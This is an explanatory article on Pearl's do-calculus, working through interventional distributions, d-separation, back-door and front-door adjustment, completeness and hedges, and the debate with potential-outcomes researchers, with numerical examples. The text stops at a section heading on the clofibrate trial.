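# Pearl's do-calculus: inferring the effects of interventions from observation

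## Setting a variable versus observing it

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for inferring what would happen to one variable if someone set another from outside, using only observational data and a diagram of what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the rules in 1995. They matter most in fields such as epidemiology and the social sciences, where questions are usually causal and randomised experiments are often too expensive or unethical. The calculus depends on distinguishing two probabilities that are easy to confuse: the probability of an outcome given that a variable is observed to have a certain value, and the probability of that outcome given that the variable is set to that value.

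A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without it.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover | 320 of 400 recover |
| Severe | 200 of 400 recover | 40 of 100 recover |
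| All patients | 290 of 500 (0.58) | 360 of 500 (0.72) |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in each group, yet treated patients as a whole do worse than untreated ones because four in five of them were severely ill before treatment. An insurer who knows only that a patient received the treatment should estimate that patient's chance of recovery at 0.58. A hospital deciding on a policy should instead compare the recovery rates each policy would produce. If it treated all 1,000 patients, 450 mild and 250 severe ones would recover, a rate of 0.70. If it treated nobody, the rate would be 0.60.

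Let X stand for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The insurer's figure is the conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1). The hospital's is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), where do(x) means setting X to x from outside. P(y | do(x)) is called the interventional distribution. It differs from P(y | x) here because severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery.

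Standard probability has no symbol for the second quantity. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture first given in 1996, Pearl (2009) gives "mud does not cause rain" as an example of a sentence that the language of probability cannot express; it can express only that mud and rain are associated. Information is missing as well as notation. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Answering that question requires causal assumptions, which observational data alone cannot verify.

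### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The structural causal model is the object that carries those assumptions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it by a set of observed variables, a set of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, a function for each observed variable that fixes its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the hospital the equations are

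Z = f_Z(U_Z)

X = f_X(Z, U_X)

Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

The three U terms are independent random disturbances. For example, U_X could be a random number between 0 and 1, with the doctor treating a severe patient whenever it is below 0.8 and a mild one whenever it is below 0.2. The method is called nonparametric because it doesn't require knowing the functions or the distribution of the disturbances.

The equals sign in these equations means "is determined by". In ordinary algebra, an equation that makes a symptom proportional to a disease can be solved for the disease, as if symptoms caused diseases. The causal graph preserves the direction. An arrow runs into each variable from every other variable in its equation, and the arrows form no cycles. Here the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. An arrow only allows for a direct effect, which may be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because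 it rules out a direct effect. Assuming that the disturbances are independent is also a strong claim, and any outside factor that influences two variables must be added to the graph as a hidden variable.

The intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is defined as the distribution of Y in this altered model. In the hospital example, do(X=1) removes the doctors' habit of treating mainly the severe cases, but it doesn't change the distribution of severity or the body's response to the drug, f_Y.

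That last assumption is called autonomy or modularity, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list it as what connects the observed world to the hypothetical one in structural models. It can fail. If treating everybody exhausted the nurses, recovery rates would change for reasons absent from f_Y. Pearl replies to this sort of objection in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014) that the analyst has then asked the wrong question, and should ask for the effect of the real policy, including its side effects. This reply is logically sound, but the analyst still has to know what the side effects are.

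The do-operator also does not cover what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone is offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, guesses heads and loses. Setting the guess to heads or tails makes no difference to expected winnings, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that this person guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won $10,000. Answering such retrospective questions usually requires stronger assumptions than estimating P(y | do(x)).

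### The joint distribution before and after an intervention

When the disturbances are independent and the graph has no cycles, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes, or parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. For the hospital this gives P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Deleting the equation for X removes exactly one factor, P(x | z), because X no longer responds to severity. What remains is the truncated factorisation:

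P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z)

Summing over z gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). Ordinary conditioning gives P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x). The two expressions average the same recovery rates and differ only in the weights. Among treated patients, severe cases have a weight of 0.8, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Under the intervention, severe cases have a weight of 0.5, their share of the population.

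The same reasoning applies to graphs of any size and complexity. If all the parents of X are measured, one can compute the effect of X on any other variable by averaging over the parents' values. Work on the subject still starts from this definition of an intervention, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) uses the same truncated product. In practice, some parent of X is often unmeasured. For example, a doctor may have judged severity by how a patient looked and recorded nothing. One then needs to know whether other, measured variables can be used instead, which requires a way to trace how association travels through a graph.

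### Reading independence off the graph: d-separation

Association travels along paths, where a path is any run of arrows, whichever way they point. Three small patterns decide whether it gets through.

In a chain such as rain → mud → dirty boots, the two ends are associated, but the association disappears once we know the middle variable. If we already know how muddy the ground is, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict whether the boots are dirty. The same is true of a fork, such as barometer ← pressure → rain. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the chance of rain, so the reading predicts rain, but not among days with the same pressure.

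A collider, a variable that two arrows point into, reverses the pattern. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a witness reports whether at least one landed tails. The coins are independent, but once the witness reports that at least one did, the chance that the first coin is tails is two in three. If we then learn that the second is heads, the first must be tails. Knowing a common effect makes its independent causes informative about each other, and knowing a consequence of that effect can do the same.

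The d-separation test combines these patterns. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that a model with that graph can produce. If S leaves a path open, the two variables may be dependent given S, but they don't have to be.

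This is also the main way that data can contradict a graph. A chain Z → X → Y with independent disturbances implies that Z and Y are independent given X, so an analyst who finds otherwise in a large sample has to reject the graph. The hospital graph joins all three pairs of variables, so it implies no independence and would fit any set of records.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Such paths carry association that the treatment did not produce. A set of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Whenever a set Z satisfies it, the adjustment formula holds:

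P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the hospital the only back-door path is the fork X ← Z → Y, where Z is severity. Adjusting for severity is valid because it is not a consequence of treatment. The formula then gives the policy figures, which are 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 without.

Adjusting for Z would give the wrong answer if Z recorded a complication that the treatment can cause, instead of severity at admission, even if the table of 1,000 patients stayed the same. The arrow would then run from X to Z, so Z would be a descendant of X and no back-door path would remain. The unadjusted figures of 0.58 and 0.72 would be correct, and the treatment would be harmful. We can't choose between the two answers using any statistic computed from the table; we need the graph. Statisticians have known this sort of reversal, Simpson's paradox, for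 more than a century, and Pearl holds that it puzzles people only because they read the numbers causally.

Adjusting for every variable associated with both treatment and outcome, as older advice recommended, can go wrong when one of them is a collider. In an example from Pearl's survey, A and B are independent causes of C, A and C influence the treatment X, B and C influence the outcome Y, and X influences Y. C is a confounder, so ignoring it leaves the path X ← C → Y open. But C is also a collider on the path X ← A → C ← B → Y, so adjusting for C alone opens that path. Adjusting for C together with either A or B closes every non-causal path between X and Y. Adjusting for all available pre-treatment measurements is therefore unsafe, since some of them can add bias.

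### Identifiability, and a proof that it can fail

An effect is identifiable when the graph and the distribution of the available data together determine it uniquely, meaning that any two structural causal models that share the graph and agree on the observed distribution must also agree on P(y | do(x)). Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires this agreement only when every combination of observed values has positive probability. This condition matters because, if the hospital's doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain nothing on how severe patients fare untreated.

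The back-door criterion is one way to show that an effect is identifiable. Finding two models that match on the data but differ on the effect is enough to show that it is not identifiable. Such models exist, for example, for the graph in which X causes Y and a hidden variable U affects both.

In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. U has no influence, which the graph allows. In model B, U is a fair coin, X equals U, and Y copies U with probability 0.9. The arrow from X to Y has zero strength in this model.

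Both models produce X=1 and Y=1 together with probability 0.45, both values 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the mixed combinations with probability 0.05. If we set X to 1 in model A, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In model B, X no longer depends on the coin after the intervention, but Y still copies the coin, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Setting X to 0 gives 0.1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. The same data are therefore consistent with a treatment that has a very large effect and with one that has none, and a bigger sample would only give more precise estimates of the same four probabilities.

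Shpitser and Pearl (2008) give the familiar example of smoking and lung cancer in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. The two might be correlated because smoking causes cancer, or because one gene disposes people to both. Without further assumptions, the correlation is consistent with either explanation.

Pearl calls this graph the bow pattern, after the arc of hidden confounding that spans the arrow from X to Y. The effect of X on Y also can't be identified when the pattern is part of a larger graph. For example, in a clinical trial that randomises who is assigned a drug but cannot make patients take it, hidden traits may influence both who complies and who recovers. Randomised assignment then puts bounds on the effect of taking the drug, but does not in general determine its exact value. An economist willing to assume that the effect is linear can estimate it from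 the same data.

### Where the calculus came from

Few of these pieces were new in 1995. By 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright had combined linear equations with arrow diagrams and used them to infer the strength of causes from correlations. Critics accused him of extracting causation from correlation. According to the history of the field in Pearl's *Causal Inference* (2022), Wright replied that his conclusions came from correlations combined with causal assumptions.

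The idea of intervention came from the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. To predict consumption under a government that holds national income at a chosen level, he altered the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and investment. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, a paper that finds limits in the do-calculus as a tool for economic models, also credits him with separating the definition of a causal quantity from the question of whether data can identify it. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold went further and deleted the equation for the variable being set. In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins derived a formula for the effect of a sequence of treatments using potential outcomes, the values that a unit's outcome would take under each treatment. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines reached the same formula by removing arrows from a graph, and Pearl acknowledged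 that their 1993 book inspired much of his paper.

Pearl applied d-separation, which he and colleagues had developed in the 1980s for probabilistic reasoning by computer, to the problem of hidden variables. The back-door criterion followed in 1993. *A Causal Calculus for Statistical Research* (1995), an early version of the calculus, proposed two kinds of conditioning, one on observing X=x and the other on set(X=x), the forerunner of do(x). The full paper appeared the same year in the statistics journal *Biometrika*. Pearl recalls that the journal's editor, Philip Dawid, overruled every negative reviewer to print it. Pearl's book *Causality*, which gathered the theory together, came out in 2000, with a second edition in 2009.

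The *Biometrika* paper added a method for graphs that the back-door criterion cannot handle, including the one in its opening example. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and raise oat yields. They choose the plots themselves, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. That population is also linked to the number of birds and other predators, also unmeasured, which affects the yield through the number of eelworms left at the end of the season. The end-of-season eelworm count is the only measured variable on this back-door path, but fumigation changes that count, so adjusting for it would violate the criterion. Pearl still derives a formula for the total effect of fumigation from the measured quantities, by adjusting in several stages. No such formula would exist if a hidden common cause linked the end-of-season count to the yield.

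## Deriving an effect with the three rules

The do-calculus is a system for rewriting one probability expression as another. A derivation starts from P(y | do(x)) and changes it one step at a time. If it reaches an expression with no "do", the effect is identifiable, and that expression shows how to compute it from observational data. The expressions in between usually mix actions with observations. For example, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y among the cases where Z turns out to be z after someone has set X to x.

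### The three rules

Each rule allows a particular rewriting if a d-separation test holds in a copy of the causal graph with certain arrows removed. Removing the arrows into X gives the graph that applies after someone sets X. Removing the arrows out of X leaves only the back-door paths from X. Pearl marks the first removal with a bar above the variable's name and the second with a bar below it.

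Let X, Y, Z and W be sets of variables with no members in common. X and W may be empty.

Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

This is ordinary d-separation, applied after the intervention. Deleting the equation for X leaves the remaining disturbances independent, so the altered model is still a structural causal model and the test still works. In the clinical trial where some patients don't follow their assignment, assignment can help predict recovery among patients who took the drug, because taking the drug is a collider between assignment and the hidden traits that affect recovery. If someone makes every patient take the drug, the arrows into treatment disappear, and assignment no longer helps predict recovery.

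Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Once the arrows out of Z are removed, any path left between Z and Y is a back-door path. If X and W block all of these paths, the remaining association between Z and Y comes entirely from the effect of Z, so setting Z to z and observing Z = z give the same distribution for Y.

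Rule 3, adding or dropping an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of any member of W. One looks for these ancestors after removing the arrows into X.

If W is empty, the rule only requires that Z has no open route to Y through its outgoing arrows, so that setting Z cannot affect Y. The proviso about ancestors matters when W contains a consequence of Z. Suppose an infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises a thermometer reading. Normally a high reading is evidence of infection. If a doctor fixes the temperature from outside, the reading reflects only the doctor's choice and is no longer evidence of infection. So P(infection | do(temperature), reading) differs from P(infection | reading), and the action cannot be dropped. Cutting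 the arrow from infection to temperature would separate the two in the graph and wrongly permit dropping the action. Because temperature is an ancestor of the reading, the proviso keeps that arrow and the rule does not apply.

Two of the rules are enough to recover the adjustment formula for the hospital. Ordinary probability allows us to split the effect of treatment by severity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

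Severity blocks the only back-door path, so rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). Treatment does not affect severity, so rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, show that rule 1 is never necessary, because whenever it applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and rule 3 can then drop the action. This works because removing more arrows can only separate more variables.

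### The front-door formula

In Pearl's main example, smoking X leaves tar Z in the lungs, and tar causes cancer Y. A hidden factor U, such as a gene, influences both smoking and cancer, so back-door adjustment cannot give the effect of smoking on cancer. The arrows are X → Z, Z → Y, U → X and U → Y, with no direct arrow from X to Y or from U to Z. Assuming this graph is correct, the derivation finds the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer, and then combines them.

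For the effect of smoking on tar, remove the arrows out of X. The only path left between X and Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, which the collider Y blocks. Rule 2 therefore gives

P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x)

The effect of tar on cancer takes more work, because the back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y is open. Smoking lies on that path and is measured, so we split by it:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x P(y | do(z), x) P(x | do(z))

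In the graph without the arrows into Z, the collider Y separates X from Z, and rule 3 reduces P(x | do(z)) to P(x). In the graph without the arrows out of Z, observing X blocks the back-door path, and rule 2 reduces P(y | do(z), x) to P(y | z, x). Hence

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x P(y | x, z) P(x)

This is back-door adjustment, with smoking as the confounder of tar and cancer.

To combine the two effects, we split the effect of smoking by tar:

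P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

We already have P(z | do(x)). No rule will remove do(x) directly from P(y | do(x), z), because U still connects smoking to cancer. The way round this is to add a second action. In the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z, nothing connects Z to Y, so rule 2 turns the observation z into do(z). In the graph without the arrows into X or Z, nothing connects X to Y, so rule 3 drops do(x):

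P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z))

Substituting the earlier results gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

Here x′ runs over all values of smoking, whatever value x the intervention sets. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) writes out the same derivation as seven rewriting steps: two use ordinary probability, three use rule 2 and two use rule 3.

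Some invented data illustrate the formula. Half the population smokes. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The cancer rates are as follows:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Non-smokers | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The observed rate among smokers is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Among non-smokers it is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. To find the effect of tar, average each column over the whole population, half of whom smoke. This gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 with tar and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 without it. Then weight these two rates by how often each value of smoking produces tar:

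P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.53

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.37

Smoking therefore raises the risk of cancer by 16 percentage points, whereas the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers differ by 46 points. The other 30 points are the difference in the table between smokers and non-smokers with the same tar status. In the graph, smoking affects cancer only through tar, so this difference must come from the hidden factor. If smoking also damaged the lungs in some other way, part of the 30 points would be a real effect that the formula leaves out.

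The same formula holds for any graph in which Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, no back-door path from X to Z is open, and X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. Tar is a consequence of smoking, so a single back-door adjustment could not use it. The front-door formula uses it by adjusting in two stages, much as in the eelworm example.

The calculus also reaches effects that neither criterion covers. Tikka and Karvanen (2017), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, derive one for a graph with an additional measured variable W, where neither W nor Z nor the pair meets the front-door conditions. The result is

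P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_z P(z | x, w) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z, w) P(x′ | w)

This amounts to applying the front-door formula within each level of W and then averaging over W.

### When no derivation turns up

The rules don't indicate which one to apply next. The front-door derivation had to add an action before it could remove any, so someone who only tried to remove actions would have got stuck. A failed search could therefore mean that the effect is not identifiable, or that the analyst missed a step. In 1995 it could also mean that the three rules were insufficient, because Pearl did not know whether they could derive every identifiable effect.

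The three rules are complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the full observational distribution, some finite sequence of the rules derives it. Two pairs of researchers proved this independently in 2006. Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, gave an algorithm that computes an effect whenever it is identifiable, and a graphical condition for when it is not. Huang and Valtorta started from a different complete algorithm, which relies on only two lemmas about graphs, and showed that both lemmas follow from rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability.

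The algorithm always stops, and it either returns a formula for the effect or establishes that none exists. Failing to derive a formula by hand does not establish this, even though the rules are complete. Tikka and Karvanen implemented the algorithm in the statistical language R.

### Splitting the graph into confounded groups

The algorithm first sorts the measured variables into groups called c-components. Two variables belong to the same group if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. A variable with no hidden confounder forms a group by itself. In the smoking graph, the groups are {X, Y}, which U links, and {Z}.

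Jin Tian, whose earlier algorithm Shpitser and Pearl simplified, proved that the observational distribution is always a product with one factor per group. Each factor is the distribution that the group would have if someone set all the other measured variables, and each can be computed from the data. For smoking,

P(x, z, y) = P(x, y | do(z)) × P(z | do(x, y))

where P(x, y | do(z)) equals P(x) P(y | x, z) and P(z | do(x, y)) equals P(z | x).

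To find the effect of smoking, the algorithm takes X out of the graph. U then influences only one remaining variable, so Z and Y fall into separate groups, and the problem splits in two:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x, y)) P(y | do(x, z))

The factor for Z is P(z | x). Y belongs to the larger group {X, Y}, whose factor is P(x) P(y | x, z). Setting Z stops smoking from affecting cancer, so the algorithm can sum smoking out of that factor, giving Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z). Multiplying the two factors and summing over z gives the front-door formula again.

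On larger graphs, the algorithm repeats these two operations, discarding variables that are not ancestors of the ones it needs and splitting the rest into groups. It can't continue if it needs the factor for a smaller group inside a larger group that contains a treated variable, and every member of the larger group is an ancestor of the smaller group. It then has no variables left to discard, and it can't split the larger group because hidden confounders connect its members.

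### Hedges

Shpitser and Pearl call the structure responsible for such a failure a hedge. It consists of two sets of variables, a larger one that contains a treated variable and a smaller one inside it that does not. In each set, hidden confounders link all the members, and each member has at most one arrow to another member, ignoring surplus arrows. Both sets end in the same variables, which either belong to Y or still influence Y after X is set. The name comes from picturing the smaller set growing branches to become the larger one, and the intervention trimming them. In the bow pattern, the larger set is {X, Y} and the smaller one is {Y}.

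A larger hedge appears if we add a second hidden factor V to the smoking graph, such as air pollution that deposits tar and causes cancer. Its larger set is now {X, Z, Y} and its smaller set is {Z, Y}. In their general proof, Shpitser and Pearl build two models from coin tosses, and the construction is short enough to carry out here.

Let U and V be fair coins with values 0 and 1. In model A, every measured variable equals 1 if an odd number of its direct causes equal 1, and 0 otherwise. X therefore copies U, and Z is 1 when exactly one of X and V is 1. Y depends on Z, U and V, and an even number of these always equal 1, so Y is always 0. Model B uses the same rule, except that the members of the smaller set don't depend on anything outside it. Z copies V, and Y depends only on Z and V, which are equal, so Y is always 0. In the observational data from both models, X and Z are independent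 fair coins and Y is always 0.

If someone sets X to either value, the two models give different results. In model A, X no longer carries any information about U, so U stops cancelling and Y equals 1 half the time. In model B, Y stays at 0. With pollution added as a cause of both tar and cancer, the effect of smoking is therefore not identifiable from the graph and the data, and the front-door formula would be wrong to use.

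For a single treatment X, there is a quicker check. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) cites a result of Tian and Pearl that the effect of X on all the other variables jointly is identifiable exactly when no chain of hidden confounders connects X to one of its children. In the original smoking graph, no such chain connects smoking to tar, so the joint effect is identifiable. Adding pollution creates a chain from smoking through cancer to tar, so the joint effect is no longer identifiable.

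That paper, also from 2006, extends completeness to effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z). A doctor who chooses each treatment based on earlier test results needs these quantities to predict the outcome of the whole policy. The method uses rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into actions, then runs the original algorithm on what is left.

### What to do after a failure

A hedge means that the analyst needs new information or further assumptions to find the treatment's effect, not that the effect is zero. Pearl notes that measuring an additional variable partway along an arrow can make an effect identifiable, as measuring tar does for the effect of smoking, and never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable. Adding arrows or hidden confounders to a graph can only make identification harder, because it removes separations that the rules depend on.

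Another option is to experiment on something easier to control. Researchers can't easily set people's cholesterol directly, but they can randomise their diets. If diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, then by rule 3, adding do(diet) doesn't change the effect of cholesterol. We can therefore look for the effect of cholesterol in a population with randomised diets, which may be identifiable when the original effect is not. It is identifiable if nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease in that population, or if a suitable intermediate variable between them is measured.

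Sometimes the analyst already has a formula, perhaps from a colleague or an older version of the graph, and wants to know whether it is correct. Running the identification algorithm isn't enough to check this, because it returns only one correct formula when several may exist. In Freni and colleagues' example, the smoking graph with a measured confounder, the algorithm returns the back-door formula, although the front-door formula is also correct. Searching through possible derivations will eventually confirm any formula that the rules can derive, but the search may never end if the formula is incorrect.

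One proposed way to check a formula is to test it on randomly generated models that fit the graph and look for a disagreement with the true effect. In one example, an analyst adjusts for a common consequence of treatment and outcome. Setting the treatment to 1 gives a true average outcome of 1, but the formula gives −1/3. One such disagreement refutes a formula. Agreement is weaker evidence, and the method's guarantee covers only the family of distributions from which the models are drawn.

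### An answer that the rules cannot reach

The 2006 proofs assume that the analyst has the joint distribution of all the measured variables. Often the data come in pieces, as when several surveys each record only some of the variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) prove in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that the rules are not complete for such problems.

Their example is the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, with U hidden. Three surveys supply P(X, Z), P(X, T) and P(Z, W), and the problem is to find P(W, T). No intervention is involved. For fixed values w and t, the graph makes W independent of Z given X, so

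P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z)

There is one such equation for each value of Z. The surveys supply P(z, w) and P(x, z), so these are linear equations in the unknown numbers P(w | x). W is also independent of T given X, which means that any solution can go into

P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t)

The equations may have many solutions, in which case the surveys do not determine P(w | x). They still determine P(w, t). By the symmetry of the graph, P(x, t) = Σ_z P(t | z) P(x, z). Substituting this and changing the order of summation gives

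P(w, t) = Σ_z P(t | z) Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z)

The inner sum equals P(z, w) for every solution of the equations, so all the solutions lead to the same answer.

To show that the rules can't produce this answer, Kivva and colleagues consider models in which every measured variable is −1 or 1, with

P(x, z) = (1 + c·xz)/4

P(x, t) = (1 + cb·xt)/4

P(z, w) = (1 + ca·zw)/4

P(w, t) = (1 + cab·wt)/4

Here a measures the strength of the link from X to W, b the link from Z to T, and c the link between X and Z. We can get c, ca and cb from the surveys, and for the answer we need cab, which equals (ca)(cb)/c. If c is 0.2 and both ca and cb are 0.1, then cab is 0.05 and P(W=1, T=1) is 0.2625. If c is 0, W and T are independent and the true answer is 0.25, but the fraction becomes 0/0.

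Any derivation with the rules uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it would end in a fraction of polynomials. It would divide only by probabilities, which are all positive in these models, so the fraction would be defined when c is 0. Kivva and colleagues prove that any fraction of polynomials that gives the right answer whenever c is not 0 has a zero denominator when all three survey quantities are 0. So no derivation can exist. A person can solve the problem by treating c = 0 as a separate case or by picking any solution of the linear equations, but neither is a step in the calculus.

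Pearl wrote in 2012 that the completeness proofs had settled nonparametric identification. Kivva and colleagues confirm, under a formal definition of completeness, that in the standard problem the rules derive every effect that the graph and the full observational distribution determine. They confirm the same for data from experiments that each measure one set of variables while setting all the others. For an arbitrary collection of partial datasets, however, an effect may be identifiable even when the rules provably yield no formula for it, and no complete method for deciding whether it is identifiable is yet known.

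## Judging the assumptions: the dispute with the potential-outcomes school

The conclusions of a derivation are only as reliable as the graph it starts from. *Biometrika* printed Pearl's 1995 paper with nine comments and a rejoinder. Most of the commentators admired the mathematics, but several doubted that researchers would often know enough to draw the graph. Some of the most persistent doubts have come from the potential-outcomes school, which the statistician Donald Rubin founded in the 1970s by extending Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments.

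### Potential outcomes and ignorability

A potential outcome Y(x) is the value a unit's outcome would take if its treatment were x. Each patient in the hospital example has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which researchers can't observe because they see only one of the two values for each patient. They therefore usually estimate averages, such as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], and pay close attention to how units came to receive their treatments.

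If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, treatment is independent of both potential outcomes, and comparing the two groups is fair. If doctors decide, the analyst may instead assume ignorability, meaning that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same measured characteristics Z:

X ⊥ {Y(0), Y(1)} | Z

In the hospital, this means that among equally severe cases, the patients whom doctors treated had the same prospects, with or without the drug, as those they left untreated. The analyst also needs consistency, the assumption that a patient who receives treatment x shows the outcome Y(x). Then

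P(Y(x)=y) = Σ_z P(Y(x)=y | z) P(z) = Σ_z P(Y(x)=y | x, z) P(z) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The second step uses ignorability and the third uses consistency. The result is the adjustment formula that the back-door criterion gives.

The two approaches agree because Pearl defines Y(x) inside a structural causal model. It is the value of Y after do(x), with the unit's disturbances unchanged. P(Y(x)=y) is therefore the same quantity as P(y | do(x)). His rejoinder gives two rules for translating a graph into statements about potential outcomes. A missing arrow means that once someone has set all of a variable's parents, setting other variables makes no difference to it. The absence of hidden common causes means that the corresponding potential outcomes are independent. For the smoking graph, the most important statements are

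Y(z) = Y(x, z)

Z(x) ⊥ {X, Y(z)}

The first means that smoking does not affect cancer risk once tar is fixed. The second means that the amount of tar a person would accumulate at a given level of smoking is unrelated to whether they actually smoke and to how they would respond to tar.

Pearl remarks that it is not easy to see that these assumptions suffice, but the proof is short. By the first statement, Y(x) equals Y(z) at whatever value z the variable Z(x) takes. The second statement then gives

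P(Y(x)=y) = Σ_z P(Z(x)=z) P(Y(z)=y)

The same statement implies that Z(x) is independent of X, and that tar is independent of Y(z) among people who smoke the same amount. The two factors then reduce to the same expressions as in the earlier derivation and give the front-door formula. The two schools therefore agree on what follows from a given set of assumptions.

Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, argues that the frameworks can express the same causal situations and differ in practical choices about modelling. His example is consistency, which is a theorem in Pearl's framework but which some researchers in Rubin's tradition treat as an assumption to check case by case. Suppose a job programme helps volunteers, but people forced into it resent it and gain nothing. A researcher who studies only volunteers may not want to take a position on the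 effect of compulsion. Pearl's approach requires a model that is right about both groups, which can then answer more questions.

### Which assumptions people can judge

The practical disagreement is about which form of assumption a researcher can assess. In *Comments on Nick Huntington-Klein's review "Pearl before economists"*, Pearl (2023) asks readers to take any three variables whose causal relations they know and judge whether ignorability statements like the one above hold for them. He believes that nobody can do this reliably, and that knowledge comes in the form of causes and effects. Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes offered some support in their 1995 comment, reporting that they had heard many statistically trained people deny, before doing the calculation, that two independent causes become dependent given their common effect.

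The economist Guido Imbens, by contrast, holds in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) that ignorability is so familiar to economists that naming it is enough. He agrees that few economists could work out whether an effect is identifiable in a graph as complicated as the eelworm example. But he thinks that finding a believable graph is much harder than analysing it, and that economists do better to look for research designs with few variables.

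To illustrate, he adds two arrows to the eelworm graph, one because birds may eat the oat seeds as well as affect the eelworms, and the other because fumigation may change the birds' other food. The first arrow alone prevents identification, because it makes the bird population a hidden common cause of the end-of-season eelworm count and the yield. The graph shows exactly which claim the analysis needs, namely that birds don't eat the oats, but someone still has to argue for that claim.

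A similar dispute concerns which variables to adjust for. Researchers in Rubin's tradition usually adjust for every measurement taken before treatment. Pearl's counterexample is a study of smoking and lung cancer that records seat-belt use. Attitudes to social norms affect smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to safety affect seat-belt use and lung cancer. That makes seat-belt use a collider, so adjusting for it adds bias. Imbens accepts the logic but finds it implausible that attitudes to safety have no effect on smoking. If they do affect smoking, the estimate is biased with or without the adjustment, and the analyst has to guess which bias is smaller.

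### The clofibrate trial and the need for a warrant

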